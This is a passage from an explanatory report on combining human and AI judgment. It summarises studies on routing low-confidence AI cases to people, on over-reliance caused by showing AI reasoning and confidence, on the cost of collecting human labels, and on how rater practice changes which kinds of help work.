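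Later studies had much less success. Xu and colleagues tried routing across a wider range of questions and gained 0.4 points over the AI alone, an effect their study was too small to detect reliably. On the test questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people only 28.4%, so handing all of those questions to people would have made the results worse.

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of human answers. Even when they used the test results to pick the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the person or the AI, whichever was better. People could have corrected many of the AI's errors, but the rules could not pick out those errors. A right answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one 73% of the time, where 50% is chance.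 For agreement among the human raters, the figure was 64%.

Shi and colleagues also gave a language model written rules, based on Xu and colleagues' findings, about which questions suit people. On average, routing questions this way was no better than using the AI alone. Human strengths found on one set of tasks may not carry over to another.

### Help that leads to over-reliance

People who receive the AI's uncertain cases might do better with its help, but its answers on those cases are often wrong. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help on the 280 low-confidence sentences. A different group of raters used each kind, and another group worked without help. The researchers defined over-reliance as help making raters less accurate on sentences the AI got wrong.

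Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and judgments did very well (86%) when the AI was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing the AI's overall judgment with its confidence also caused over-reliance. When raters saw only the judgment, the drop was not statistically significant. Showing two AI arguments for opposite conclusions neither helped nor hurt.

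Showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. When the AI's judgment was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the AI was wrong, the evidence may still have helped, but the difference in accuracy (64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters) could be due to chance.

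When the researchers gave the low-confidence sentences and this evidence to a larger group of raters, the combined accuracy of people and AI rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that increase may have come from practice, because the raters who had the evidence worked later and could have taken part in the earlier experiments.

Routing can also leave people with the cases where AI assistance hurts their accuracy, while the AI handles the cases where it would help. In Shi and colleagues' study, people who saw three candidate answers did better than unaided people only where the AI was right. The routing rule already used the AI's answer on most questions, so this advantage added little. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy after routing was 7.2 points lower with assisted people than with unaided people. Developers should therefore judge assistance by its effect on the cases people will decide.

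### Labels, practice and missing information

Training for the pair and learning to defer both require people's answers as well as the correct ones, and people's answers are expensive to collect. Shi and colleagues gathered 35,613 human judgments, about nine for each question, to compare three conditions. The number needed rises quickly as the gain to be detected gets smaller. In the routing example, if 100 readings of uncertain cases showed an error rate of 25%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 34%. The machine's 30% falls within that range, so the developer could not tell whether routing helped. Estimating the readers' error rate to within 5 points would take about 290 readings, and more if the rate differed between readers.

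People also change after the developer has collected their answers. Between Jain and colleagues' first and third rounds of experiments, the average unaided rater's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. In the third round, routing to unaided raters achieved 90.3% accuracy, but evidence from the AI no longer helped raters, and showing them its full output, with judgments and confidence, made them significantly less accurate. Help that suits beginners may therefore be useless or harmful once they have practised.

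A machine trained around people's weaknesses is especially vulnerable to such changes. If new staff in the earlier comparison erred on 10% of the common cases instead of 2%, they and Machine B together would err on 9.5% of cases, while Machine A alone would err on only 7.5%. Machine B's training made it less accurate on the common cases, where the new staff need help.

Better training or routing can't solve some cases because neither the person nor the machine has the information to decide them. Among the 122 test questions on which Xu and colleagues' AI was least confident, both the AI and most of the human raters were wrong on 46.7%, compared with 22.2% of all the test questions. Experts might have answered some of the questions that both got wrong, since the raters were members of the public and the questions included advanced science. But some cases may need a different test rather than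 another reader, as with the uncertain mammograms in hybrid reading.
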